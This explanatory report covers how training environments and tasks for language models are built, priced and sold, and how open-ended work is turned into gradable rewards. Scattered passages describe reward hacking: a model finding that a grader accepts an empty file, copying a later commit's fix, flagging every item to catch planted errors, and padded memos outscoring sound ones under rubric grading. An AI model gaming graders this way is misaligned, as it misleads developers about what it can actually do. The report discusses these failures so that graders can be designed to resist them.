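In *VisualSphinx*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated picture puzzles in which four images follow a rule and the model picks the image that continues the pattern. They extracted about 2,400 rules from Chinese civil service exam questions and had a language model combine and alter them into about 41,000. Another model wrote programs to draw five images that follow each rule and three that break it. This produced more than 660,000 puzzles and cost under $1,000, although two thirds of the puzzles were made by reordering the answer choices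 of others.

Three experts examined 1,200 of the puzzles, 400 at each of three difficulty levels. They judged 935, or 78%, to be as good as or better than the human-written originals in logic and complexity. But they did not estimate how many puzzles had a wrong answer, an ambiguous question or more than one valid answer. Those faults matter more for training than general quality, because a puzzle with a wrong answer rewards bad reasoning even if it is otherwise well made. The share of puzzles with such faults could be higher or lower than the remaining 22%.

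An automatic review can also miss faulty puzzles. GPT-4.1-mini gave 89.8% of the puzzles at least four points out of five for logical coherence, but it saw the intended rule and answer first, so it could confirm that the answer fitted without noticing that another option fitted too. A small model trained on the exam questions never solved 39% of the puzzles, and we can't tell from the pass rate alone which of those were hard and which were faulty.

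Feng and colleagues left the unsolved puzzles out of training and chose 10,000 with middling pass rates and high automatic review scores. Training on these raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 29.3% to 55.9% on 930 new puzzles that people had checked individually. The gains were much smaller on two outside tests of visual logic, from 24.4% to 26.5% and from 20.0% to 25.9%. Puzzles of uncertain quality can thus be useful for training, at least after careful selection.

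### Starting from a solved problem

Another way to avoid shared mistakes is to get the correct result from somewhere other than a language model. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) begins with mathematical problems about decisions such as how much stock to order or which route a delivery van should take. A program fills in random numbers, and conventional software computes the best possible result and the result of a simple default strategy. A language model then receives all the numbers and a passage from a real document, and writes the environment, which includes a scenario, a database, at least ten tools and instructions for the player.

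In one example, the player manages three components at a hardware warehouse for six days. A truck can bring six units a day, and each day with an order costs an extra 37.69. Unsold stock takes up space, and the visible forecasts of demand may be misleading. The player can use a tool to reveal the true demand for a component. The score for an attempt that earns u is

score = (u − u₀) ÷ (u* − u₀)

where u₀ is the default result and u* is the best possible one, with scores below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Here the default strategy, which trusts the forecasts, earns 22.74 and the best plan earns 45.01. An attempt that earns 40 therefore scores 17.26/22.27, or about 0.78. No language model takes part in the grading.

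The generated tools might still fail to match the original problem. Where possible, a program plays the best strategy through the tools and checks that the strategy earns the precomputed result. Shen and colleagues later tested 80 environments with three strategies, running each twice. None of the 480 runs crashed or beat the supposed best result. These tests covered eight of the eleven kinds of problem but not negotiation, which is one of the three kinds used in training. They also can't show that the written instructions are clear, because the program that plays the strategies does not have to interpret them.

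The method produced 3,300 environments for one to three cents each. Shen and colleagues used 2,200 for training, on stock control, routing and negotiation, and kept the rest for testing. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for 34 steps and compared its average scores on five kinds of problem, three of which were new to it:

| Form of the problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 0.962 | 0.992 |
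| Acting step by step, with all numbers given | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Acting step by step, with some numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

The untrained model could already do the mathematics, but it did badly when it had to use it over many steps. In one seven-day task, it planned each day separately, spent 27 of its 29 units of budget in the first three days and scored 0. After training, it planned all seven days together and scored 1.

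The gains shrank on less similar problems. They averaged 0.56 on new examples of the three training problems and 0.63 on three new kinds of optimisation problem. The average gain was 0.24 on two problems with a different structure, such as deciding when to stop looking at options, and 0.16 on three that limited how much the player could find out.

The training also helped somewhat on outside tests. The average on ten parts of a function-calling test rose from 61.3 to 64.1, and a travel-planning score rose from 0.700 to 0.794. In a simulation of running an online shop for a year, the average final balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844, above Qwen3.7-Max's 165,224. Running a shop has much in common with stock control, and some of the same researchers built the shop simulation. All the results come from a single training run.

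Shen and colleagues repeated the training with tasks from EnvScaler, a system in which a language model writes the checkers after the environment is built. With the same starting model and number of tasks and steps, the function-calling average fell to 58.6, the travel score rose to 0.753 and the shop's balance hardly changed. These results favour solving the problem first, but the two collections also differ in subject and in how they score partial success, so the order of construction may not explain the whole difference.

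The model that writes an environment doesn't have to be good at playing it. Before any training, the same 35-billion-parameter model was asked for 30 environments and produced 21 that passed the checks. In a separate series of budgeting tasks, it scored only 0.085 on the largest tasks it had built, while a copy trained on tasks of that size scored 0.946. The builder has an advantage because it sees the hidden numbers and doesn't have to find the best strategy. The method requires that software can compute the best possible result, or at least an upper limit on it, so it doesn't work for tasks such as replying to an angry customer, where no such program exists.

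### Whether later systems have solved the quality problem

*AutoGym* (2026) extends the same principle by specifying the valid solutions and the checks before it builds an environment. It warns that tasks a model writes in one pass often have only "cosmetic" difficulty, with complicated wording around a problem that similar models can easily solve.

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) instead relies on a wide range of solvers, testing its computer-use tasks on 24 combinations of models and agent software. Each task was solved by at least one combination. GPT-6 Astra solved about 60% of the tasks on the first attempt, so they were still challenging. The checkers agreed with a majority verdict 95% of the time. Different models are less likely to share a mistake than copies of one model, though they may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data.

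Automatic construction of environments has improved a good deal since Zeng and colleagues tried it. Much of the improvement comes from added safeguards, such as conventional solvers, repeated filtering and varied test models. Relying on a single model to review the environments it wrote is still risky.

### Models that play the environment

A language model can also replace the software entirely. The model in training sends a command, and a second model writes what a real terminal, website or database would return. In *OccuBench* (2026), this simulator receives the rules, a list of tools, a starting state such as the number of free hotel rooms, and notes such as "remaining_inventory decreases after each booking". No database stores the current state, so the simulator has to work it out from the conversation record at each step.

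Environments written by models let agents practise work whose software is private or whose actions are irreversible. They also let developers request rare situations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the example of a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large program should download normally and then fail while unpacking.

The Qwen team trained two simulators on more than 10 million recorded sessions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. It then simulated about 4,000 environments for reinforcement learning, more than twice DeepSeek's number. The team reports that this produced larger gains than training in real environments alone. It credits part of the advantage to complications it added deliberately, such as incomplete results that force the model to take further steps.

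However, a simulator can make a mistake at any step. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven models the complete state of a system, the code of one tool and a single call to it. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and the new state. When nothing should change, the models predicted the state correctly at least 97.5% of the time. When something should change, accuracy collapsed, as these results for DeepSeek-V3.2 show:

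| Changes to the state | Correct reply | Correct new state |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

The main danger is that what the simulator reports may not match what it records. In the expense-report example, a simulator could confirm that it had added both receipts but record only one. The model in training would get no sign of the error, and a grader that inspected the final state would fail a correct attempt. As with simulated users, two identical attempts could also get different scores.

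The test is strict because it requires an exact match and the models answered without extended reasoning. But it is easier than real use because it supplies the correct state before every call. When a simulator has to keep track of the state itself, its earlier mistakes can cause later ones. If it had an independent 95% chance of being right at each step, it would get through 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time.

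One remedy is to keep the state outside the conversation. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the simulator a structured record of the current session and rules reconstructed from real sessions. The simulator must read the record before each reply, may change only the fields that the record defines, and must note when it has made up content it could not know. Liu, Hui and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to follow a tool's code step by step, and it predicted the new state more accurately than all seven larger models in the comparison. But the model needs the tool's code, and a developer who has that code can usually run it instead of simulating it.

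## The companies that build and sell environments

A language model can write an environment for a few cents, but AI developers still pay people to make many of them. A market for this work developed in 2025. That September, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain. Anthropic, OpenAI and others were teaching models to use office software, including Salesforce's customer database and Cerner's health records system.

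Other outlets repeated the figure with small changes. Çelebi (2025), in *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents*, called it a reported plan, while ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote that Anthropic might spend "up to" $1 billion. Neither confirms the original report, which described a budget under discussion rather than money spent. ForkLog also gives a figure for OpenAI of about $1 billion in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030, but that covers human experts as well as environments. Computing power costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on it for research and development in 2026.

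### Who builds environments

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments. Nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Mechanize makes a small number of detailed environments for programming. Çelebi reports that Mechanize was working with Anthropic and offering engineers salaries of up to $500,000. Fleet and Deeptune recreate workplace software, and Halluminate simulates work in finance.

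Data-labelling firms entered the market because they already had the workers. AI developers had long paid companies such as Surge, Mercor, Turing and Scale AI to recruit people to label data and rate models' answers. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms' main advantage is that "they have the guys". The firms can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire for it. By September 2025, Surge had set up an internal organisation to build environments.

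Scale shows how quickly a seller can lose its position. In 2025 Meta bought nearly half of the company, and several of Meta's rivals stopped buying from it. Even so, Scale wrote in February 2026 that environments featured in nearly half of its new data projects (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). In December it cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI developers, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*.

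Developers also build environments themselves. This saves them the seller's profit margin and keeps their training priorities secret, and in a field such as AI research their own staff are the experts. OpenAI is assembling an in-house team to reduce its dependence on outside firms, according to Kourabi and Patel. Google already owns the software that others have to imitate, such as Docs, Sheets and Maps. Software companies are natural partners because they know their own products best. Anthropic, for example, works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help create environments or tasks, but they don't know the details.

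The large buyers purchase environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They think it wants many competing sellers so that prices fall. OpenAI buys from fewer companies but spends more on data overall. The Information reports that a central team manages these contracts at OpenAI, while individual teams or researchers at some other developers often sign their own.

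Most start-ups keep their environments private and sell them under exclusive contracts. Prime Intellect instead runs the Environments Hub, an open collection that gives smaller developers access to ready-made environments. The company sells these developers the computing power to run the environments. It has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research tasks, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv, another open project for sharing environments, in October 2025. An open collection can spread common standards, but it gives no developer an advantage over its rivals, and that advantage is a large part of what the biggest buyers pay for.

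### How a commissioned task is made

Software engineers usually build the environment, while specialists in the subject write the tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, the specialists' contracts typically last at least three months.

In August 2026, for example, Halluminate published 88 tasks based on anonymised private-equity transactions, which deal professionals wrote and reviewed. In one, the model had to revise a statement of work using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms of the deal changed along the way, so the model had to find and apply the latest instructions without altering provisions meant to stay the same. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% across the 88 tasks. Halluminate made these tasks for testing, but it uses such failures to decide which training environments to build.

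Companies differ in how they produce tasks, but a careful process looks roughly like this:

1. **Writing.** An expert writes the instruction, collects the files, works out a solution and specifies how to score an attempt.
2. **Blind solve.** A second expert, who has not seen the solution, tries the task with only the material the model will get. A different answer may mean that the instruction is ambiguous or the first expert made a mistake.
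3. **Trial attempts.** A strong model tries the task many times. The pass rate shows how hard the task is, and the successful attempts may reveal cheating. In a code repository, for example, the model might look up a later commit that contains the fix.
4. **Revision.** The builders repair the instruction or the grader and test the task again. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for reward hacking.
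5. **Delivery.** The buyer receives the environment, the tasks and the graders, often packaged in containers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires most of its suppliers to build on particular software frameworks.

The blind solve and the trial attempts catch different faults. If a model fails 64 out of 64 attempts, the task may be broken or just hard, since a model with a true pass rate of 2% would do so about a quarter of the time. A successful blind solve shows that the task is possible. But a model in training might discover that the grader also accepts an empty file, which an honest expert is unlikely to notice.

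Buyers also look at the collection of tasks as a whole. Barber and Denain's interviewees want the model to solve most tasks at least occasionally, but one suggested including some with a pass rate of 0% alongside others at 5% and 30%, because the model may learn to solve the hardest ones later in training. Another wanted tasks that draw on shared skills, so that progress on one helps with the next.

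Several interviewees said that the hardest part is making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said that finding experts is relatively easy, but managing them and checking their work is not. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies worried that contractors would have a language model write the tasks for them. The buyer would then pay an expert's price for a task with the same weaknesses as any other model-written one. Another founder said that only the difficulty of producing enough good tasks limited the company's revenue.

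According to the interviews, demand is strong for programming tasks and growing for office work such as filing reports, updating customer records and making slides. One founder expected office work to "explode" because developers favour tasks that are both valuable and easy to quantify. Another said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. New environments therefore mainly cover work that people already know how to grade.

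### Prices

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from another nine. Four more checked the article without adding information. The interviewees worked for environment companies and for leading and newer AI developers, and the article quotes them by role, not name. The prices are what these people remember or have seen, and some of them sell environments, so the figures are best read as rough ranges for early 2026.

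| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| An especially complex programming task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Kourabi and Patel, the source of the $20,000 figure for a website, report that OpenAI bought hundreds of such copies to train ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser. Even 500 copies of simple websites would cost only about $10 million, a small part of a $1 billion budget. Tasks could account for much more of it, since $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, which would cover 150 to 2,500 tasks at the same prices.

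Two founders independently gave the price multiple for exclusive rights. Sellers have reason to charge more for exclusivity because they give up the chance to sell the same product to other developers at almost no extra cost. Exclusivity also lets the developer hide what it is training its models to do.

Much of the price pays for people's time. ForkLog reports that about 20% of the contractors at Labelbox, which supplies experts to OpenAI and others, earned more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned more than $120. At $90 an hour, a task that takes one expert five hours to write and a second expert two hours to solve blind would cost $630 in pay, not including the cost of building the software and testing the grader.

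### How much checking is worth

A bad task wastes the computing power a developer uses to train on it as well as the purchase price. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate this cost for Mechanize. They wrote in August 2025 that an attempt at a demanding task used about 100,000 tokens, and they expected this to reach 500,000 within a year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which is what customers then paid for output from Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. One attempt would therefore cost $7.50. They assumed 64 attempts in each training run and five runs that use the same task:

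$7.50 × 64 × 5 = $2,400

Suppose that a task costs $500 and that one task in ten has a defect that makes it useless. The one-in-ten rate is only an assumption for the example. The expected loss per task is then

0.1 × ($500 + $2,400) = $290

A check that caught every defect before the developer paid for the task or trained on it would save $290 per task on average, so it is worth at most that much. At $90 an hour, $290 buys a little over three hours of an expert's time, which may be enough for a blind solve of a short task but not of one that takes a whole day. A check that finds only half of the defects is worth at most $145. If the developer has already bought the task and can't return it, a check can save only the computing cost, so even one that catches every defect is worth at most $240.

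These limits depend heavily on the estimate of computing cost, which may be too high. Erdil and colleagues say they took the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-AI reported using 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero. Erdil and colleagues also use the customer price, because a developer could sell the computing power instead of training with it, but this holds only if there are enough customers to buy it. A contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, quoted there by a commenter called jsd, suggested that a hard programming task might need 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, for a total of $10 to $1,000. Mechanize's figure of 320 attempts falls within that range, so the disagreement is mostly about the cost of each attempt.

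| Assumption | Computing cost per task | Expected loss on a $500 task |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's estimate | $2,400 | $290 |
| Mechanize's estimate with 16 attempts per run | $600 | $110 |
| Mechanize's estimate, with the task dropped after one run | $480 | $98 |
| Alignment Forum estimate, upper figure | $1,000 | $150 |
| Alignment Forum estimate, lower figure | $10 | $51 |

The third row matters because some defects are easier to notice during training than others. If a task is impossible, every attempt fails, and the developer can drop it after the first run. A task that rewards the wrong behaviour is harder to spot because its pass rate can look normal.

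The $290 limit assumes that a defective task teaches the model nothing, but a faulty grader can teach the model to cut corners and make it worse at sound tasks. Preventing that could be worth much more than the price of one task. This helps explain why buyers care so much about reward hacking, and why sellers work so hard on quality even though the direct saving per task is modest.

Erdil and colleagues also predicted that within about a year developers would spend a few thousand dollars per task on their main models and would move away from generated tasks and cheap contract work. They argue that buying poor tasks for an expensive training run is like putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. Mechanize sells carefully made tasks, so this prediction suits its business. The argument shows that a useless task wastes money in training even if the task itself is free. But Erdil and colleagues offer no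 experiment showing that a $2,000 task teaches a model more than a cheap one. The SWE-smith team's programming tasks cost about three cents each to make and still improved a model substantially. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain collected in early 2026 were also below the predicted level, though the year had not yet passed.

### Growth and consolidation in 2026

Mercor has become one of the largest sellers. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese article based on fundraising documents that The Information obtained, reports that Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that develop AI models. Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin in the second quarter was 33%. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in July that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. If he multiplied one month's revenue by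 twelve, June's revenue was about $167 million, compared with a monthly average of $102 million over the half-year. Both figures can be right if revenue grew very fast. They cover all of Mercor's data work, not just environments.

In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune for an undisclosed sum. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's network of experts writes tasks and the means of checking them, while Deeptune supplies the simulated software in which the tasks take place. Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years, and Mercor was already a customer. Foody had personally invested in Deeptune's $43 million funding round in March, and said the possibility of later buying the company was "in a lot of ways the main motivation".

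In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Some of the money went to employees who sold shares, but the company has not said how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Investors have also backed smaller companies. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July, partly from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October Plato raised $16 million to pay professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations. Plato says it scores both a model's result and how the model reached it, to make its tests harder to game. The same month, Mercor's competitor micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). These sums show what investors and sellers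 expect, but they are not evidence that the environments work.

Halluminate raised $30 million in October with nine employees. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that the company was profitable, that four of the five leading American developers of closed models were paying customers, and that annualised revenue had passed the "mid-eight figures". That usually means around $50 million, or more than $5 million per employee.

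Wu also estimates that Halluminate's environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful to the best models, which means multiplying complexity by 2.8 to 4 each year. Wu counts longer attempts, harder reasoning and larger numbers of files as complexity, so there is no single measure that an outsider could test. The claim also implies that customers must keep buying. The basic idea is sound, since a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves. But if the cost of building environments rises as fast as their complexity, each new generation will be much more expensive unless models do more of the building.

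The Information doubts that start-ups selling environments have any lasting advantage over competitors. A new company can quickly reach $10 million in annualised revenue with a few contracts, which also makes it easy for the next one to catch up. Business Today's *Meet Ali Ansari*, a profile of micro1's founder, adds the risks that AI developers will do the work themselves and that new models will need less training data. Ansari says micro1 made about $11 million in net profit on $86 million of revenue in September 2026.

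Mercor is now looking for customers beyond AI developers. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that professional work depends on knowing how people do a task in general and how a particular company does it, and that models lack both kinds of knowledge. Mercor therefore offers to build tests from a company's own work and to train models on it. Mercor is betting that companies will pay for this, at least for their more important work, though Patel doubted that training a separate model for each small local task would be worthwhile.

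Mercor has published the results of training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. At the prices Barber and Denain found, 1,928 tasks would cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. The gain is large for so few tasks, but the figures come from Mercor, which sells the tasks, and the trained model still failed nearly three times out of four.

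### Sales to Chinese developers

American companies also sell environments to Chinese AI developers. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reported that American firms were selling them roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, and it linked at least nine firms to these sales.

The estimate comes from a Forbes investigation. According to EconoTimes, two entrepreneurs told Forbes that they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers what the six largest Chinese developers spend each year with American data-labelling firms on all kinds of data, and Forbes gave no separate figure for environments. The estimate is therefore third-hand and too broad to show the size of the trade in environments.

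The evidence for some individual sales is better. ChinaTalk examined data showing that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes reported that China provided 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which would be less than $12 million given the company's total for the half-year. AfterQuery, a smaller seller, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annualised revenue from Chinese customers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments played a huge part in improving the developers' models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They do not show how they separated the environments' effect from that of the developers' other work.

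According to ChinaTalk, a developer might want exactly the same environments as its American competitors because many products on the market are faulty, and finding out which ones work takes time and computing power. Buying what Anthropic or OpenAI already uses avoids much of that. The seller has reason to agree, because another copy costs almost nothing to supply and an environment loses value as models improve. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, Forbes Bosnia and Herzegovina's account of the investigation, describes standard datasets that firms sell to many customers at a high profit. Exclusive contracts prevent direct resale, but the seller's staff still learn from their mistakes and can build something similar and better for the next customer.

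This knowledge can also spread through theft. In March 2026 a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, and the data was allegedly for sale to anyone for $1 million. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days. It is unclear how much of the stolen material was training data and how much was personal information about Mercor's workers.

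The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China but has no comparable limits on training data. ChinaTalk warns that environments for programming or biology could also help a model with cyberattacks or weapons, though it did not establish that the reported sales covered those areas. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of micro1 and Scale criticised Mercor in December 2026 for selling to Chinese customers, and that Foody rejected the accusation that the sales helped those customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to find more customers, including Chinese developers.

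## Turning open-ended work into tasks that can be graded

Much of the office work that AI developers want to train on has no single right answer. Two good reports on whether to buy a company can differ in length, emphasis and even advice, so no answer key fits both. Builders therefore substitute something a grader can score, such as one number in the report or whether it covers a list of points.

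A stand-in for the real goal can work well as a test but fail as a training target. Analysts who get the numbers right probably tend to give sound advice too, so testing their numbers gives some indication of how good their advice is. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, and if only the numbers are graded, an attempt with correct numbers and bad advice earns the same reward as one that gets both right. If good advice also takes up space or effort that could go into the numbers, training gradually removes it.

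### Keeping only the checkable part

The simplest substitute for grading a whole report is to check a figure it must contain, such as last year's earnings excluding one-off items. A program can compare that figure with a known answer, as it does for math problems.

Grading only the final answer leaves out how the model reached it and whether the figure was the right one to calculate. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) points out that two analysts can produce identical numbers even though one relied on false assumptions. Its benchmark therefore grades 21 whole assignments from private equity and investment banking. The average assignment takes a professional 27 hours and has 84 grading criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 met 54.8% of the criteria. The same model scored 67.85% for accuracy on the core analyst tasks in Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*. The score was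 lower on whole assignments, as expected, but the two tests differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much answer-only grading misses.

### Planting facts and errors

A builder can also hide something in the material, such as a sales total that doesn't match the invoices, and test whether the model finds it. The builder knows what is hidden, so the grader can check for it without judging the quality of the model's report.

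If the score counts only how many planted errors the model finds, the best strategy is to flag everything. A model that lists 60 suspicious items, including all three planted errors, gets full marks despite 57 false alarms. The builder can deduct points for false alarms, but only after making sure that the material has no other errors, which is difficult with real documents.

A model can also find a fact without using it. In one of DeepFinance's acquisition tasks, the buyer had the right to choose when the sale took effect, and a later date lowered the required price by $1.25 million. Hahn and colleagues report that several leading models noticed this right but missed the saving in every attempt. A checker that tested only for a mention of the right would have passed some of those attempts.

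Planted errors also cover only the problems the builder thought of. In a real purchase, the worst problem may be a document missing from the file.

### Reproducing a known result

Another approach is to have the model repeat work whose result is already known. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests whether models can recover published scientific laws. A model might simply remember a famous law, so the researchers also asked for each law five times without supplying data. They counted a law as memorised if at least three answers matched the published form. This check catches laws that a model can recite on request, but may miss those it recognises only after seeing the data.

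Reproducing a published result doesn't require the model to choose a problem, because someone has already decided that the question was worth asking and that the data could answer it. The reward also depends on matching the published result, even if that result is wrong or another analysis is equally defensible. And the model never has to conclude that there is nothing to find, as with the integrals that a generator builds backwards from their answers.

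### Hiding part of a text

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks from textbooks, forum posts and other writing that has no answer key. GPT-5 removes a few important steps from a passage and writes several wrong alternatives in the same style. The model in training has to pick the original text from nine options, so the checker only has to compare its choice with the right one. One passage explains why ammonia turns copper sulphate solution dark blue. The missing step is a chemical equation, and the wrong options are similar equations with different products.

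They made more than 700,000 tasks this way from mathematical proofs, programming problems without tests and university textbooks. They also tried having the model write the missing text, with another model as judge. In that version, ProRL-1.5B-v2, the small model that Zeng and colleagues trained on puzzles, failed all 16 attempts on more than 83% of the mathematics tasks, largely because it solved the whole problem and ignored the gap. When the model instead chose from three options, most tasks were too easy because it could eliminate the flawed ones. With nine options, over 70% of the tasks produced both successes and failures, which GRPO needs.

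That 70% is less encouraging than it looks, because guessing alone would produce mixed results on most tasks. A model that guesses at random among nine options has a 1 − (8/9)¹⁶, or about 85%, chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Training would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess.

Even so, the tasks helped. ProRL-1.5B-v2 received 1,100 more GPU-hours of training, either on its old data alone or with the new tasks added:

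| Subject | Gain with old data | Gain with new tasks added |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 2.71 |
| Programming | 0.95 | 2.12 |
| Science | 0.13 | 3.48 |

Zeng and colleagues' puzzles raised the science score by only 0.62 points, so hidden-text tasks can improve results in subjects where generated puzzles help little. But the science test, GPQA Diamond, is itself multiple choice, and the largest gain may partly reflect practice with that format. The same caution applies to cybersecurity, where Lu and colleagues made 180,000 tasks from web pages. Training on them raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on three tests from 74.6% to 79.0%, but more than three quarters of that gain came from one multiple-choice test. The mathematics and programming gains are better evidence because those tests mostly require the model to produce its own answer.

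The method treats the original passage as correct and the alternatives as wrong. That assumption is fairly safe for a textbook equation but less so for a forum post. Lu and colleagues hope to extend the method to law and medicine, where an alternative might be as defensible as the original. The model also practises recognising good reasoning, while most professional work requires producing it.

### Grading by rubric

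A rubric is a list of separate criteria for grading work that has no single right answer. A language model usually judges whether each attempt meets each criterion. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most of the rubrics AI developers used, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the judge's decisions into a reward with a weighted sum:

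reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a known solution, this becomes ordinary RLVR.

One question concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives a total requirement of 780 units of bicarbonate, but a safe dose for the first four hours is about 150. The rubric gives the most weight to using the formula and recommending the safe dose, and less to explaining why the patient should get only part of the total at first.

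Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, avoiding common mistakes 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with 16 attempts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The model did better when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10 than it did with the weighted sum. Compared with a judge that gave a mark without a rubric, this method produced relative gains in score of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by doctors, and 7% on GPQA Diamond.

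A second experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, helps explain where the improvement came from:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

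Using a reference answer without a rubric added 7.8 points, and a rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1. Basing the rubric on a reference answer added 12 points, but somebody has to supply that answer. In another trial, removing the weight labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so careful weighting may matter little.

HealthBench also uses rubrics, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers both in training and on the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to suit that particular grader. The models also improved on GPQA Diamond, which has fixed answers, and this is evidence that they learned more than that.

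### A sound memo and a padded one

Suppose a buyer is considering paying $50 million for a pump manufacturer and asks for a due-diligence memo, a report on what the company's records show. Management reports annual earnings of $6 million, but $1 million of that came from selling a building. The largest customer, which provides 40% of revenue, may cancel its contract if the company is sold. There is also a small lawsuit, a factory lease with two years left and some old accounting software.

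The sound memo corrects the earnings and advises the buyer to offer less and not to sign until the customer agrees to stay. It mentions the lawsuit briefly and leaves out the lease and the software because they don't affect the decision. The padded memo spends a paragraph on each of thirty risks, in alphabetical order, and recommends "proceeding with appropriate caution".

| Criterion | Weight | Sound memo | Padded memo |
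|---|---|---|---|
| Gives earnings without the building sale ($5 million) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the customer's right to cancel | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a recommendation | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the lawsuit | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the lease | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the accounting software | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | 4.7 | 3.7/4.7 = 0.79 | 4.7/4.7 = 1.00 |

The padded memo scores higher than the sound one, even though it is worse and the judge has made no mistake. In a group with four padded memos and four sound ones, GRPO gives each padded memo an advantage of +1 and each sound memo −1.

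The builder could change the second criterion so that the recommendation must depend on the customer's consent. The padded memo then drops to 0.79 and ties with the sound one. If the builder also adds a pitfall, with a weight of 0.9, for giving minor risks as much prominence as major ones, the sound memo leads by 0.82 to 0.66. But a model could still learn to make every recommendation depend on resolving every risk it lists, which would satisfy the new second criterion without any judgement about which risks matter.

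### Higher scores and worse answers

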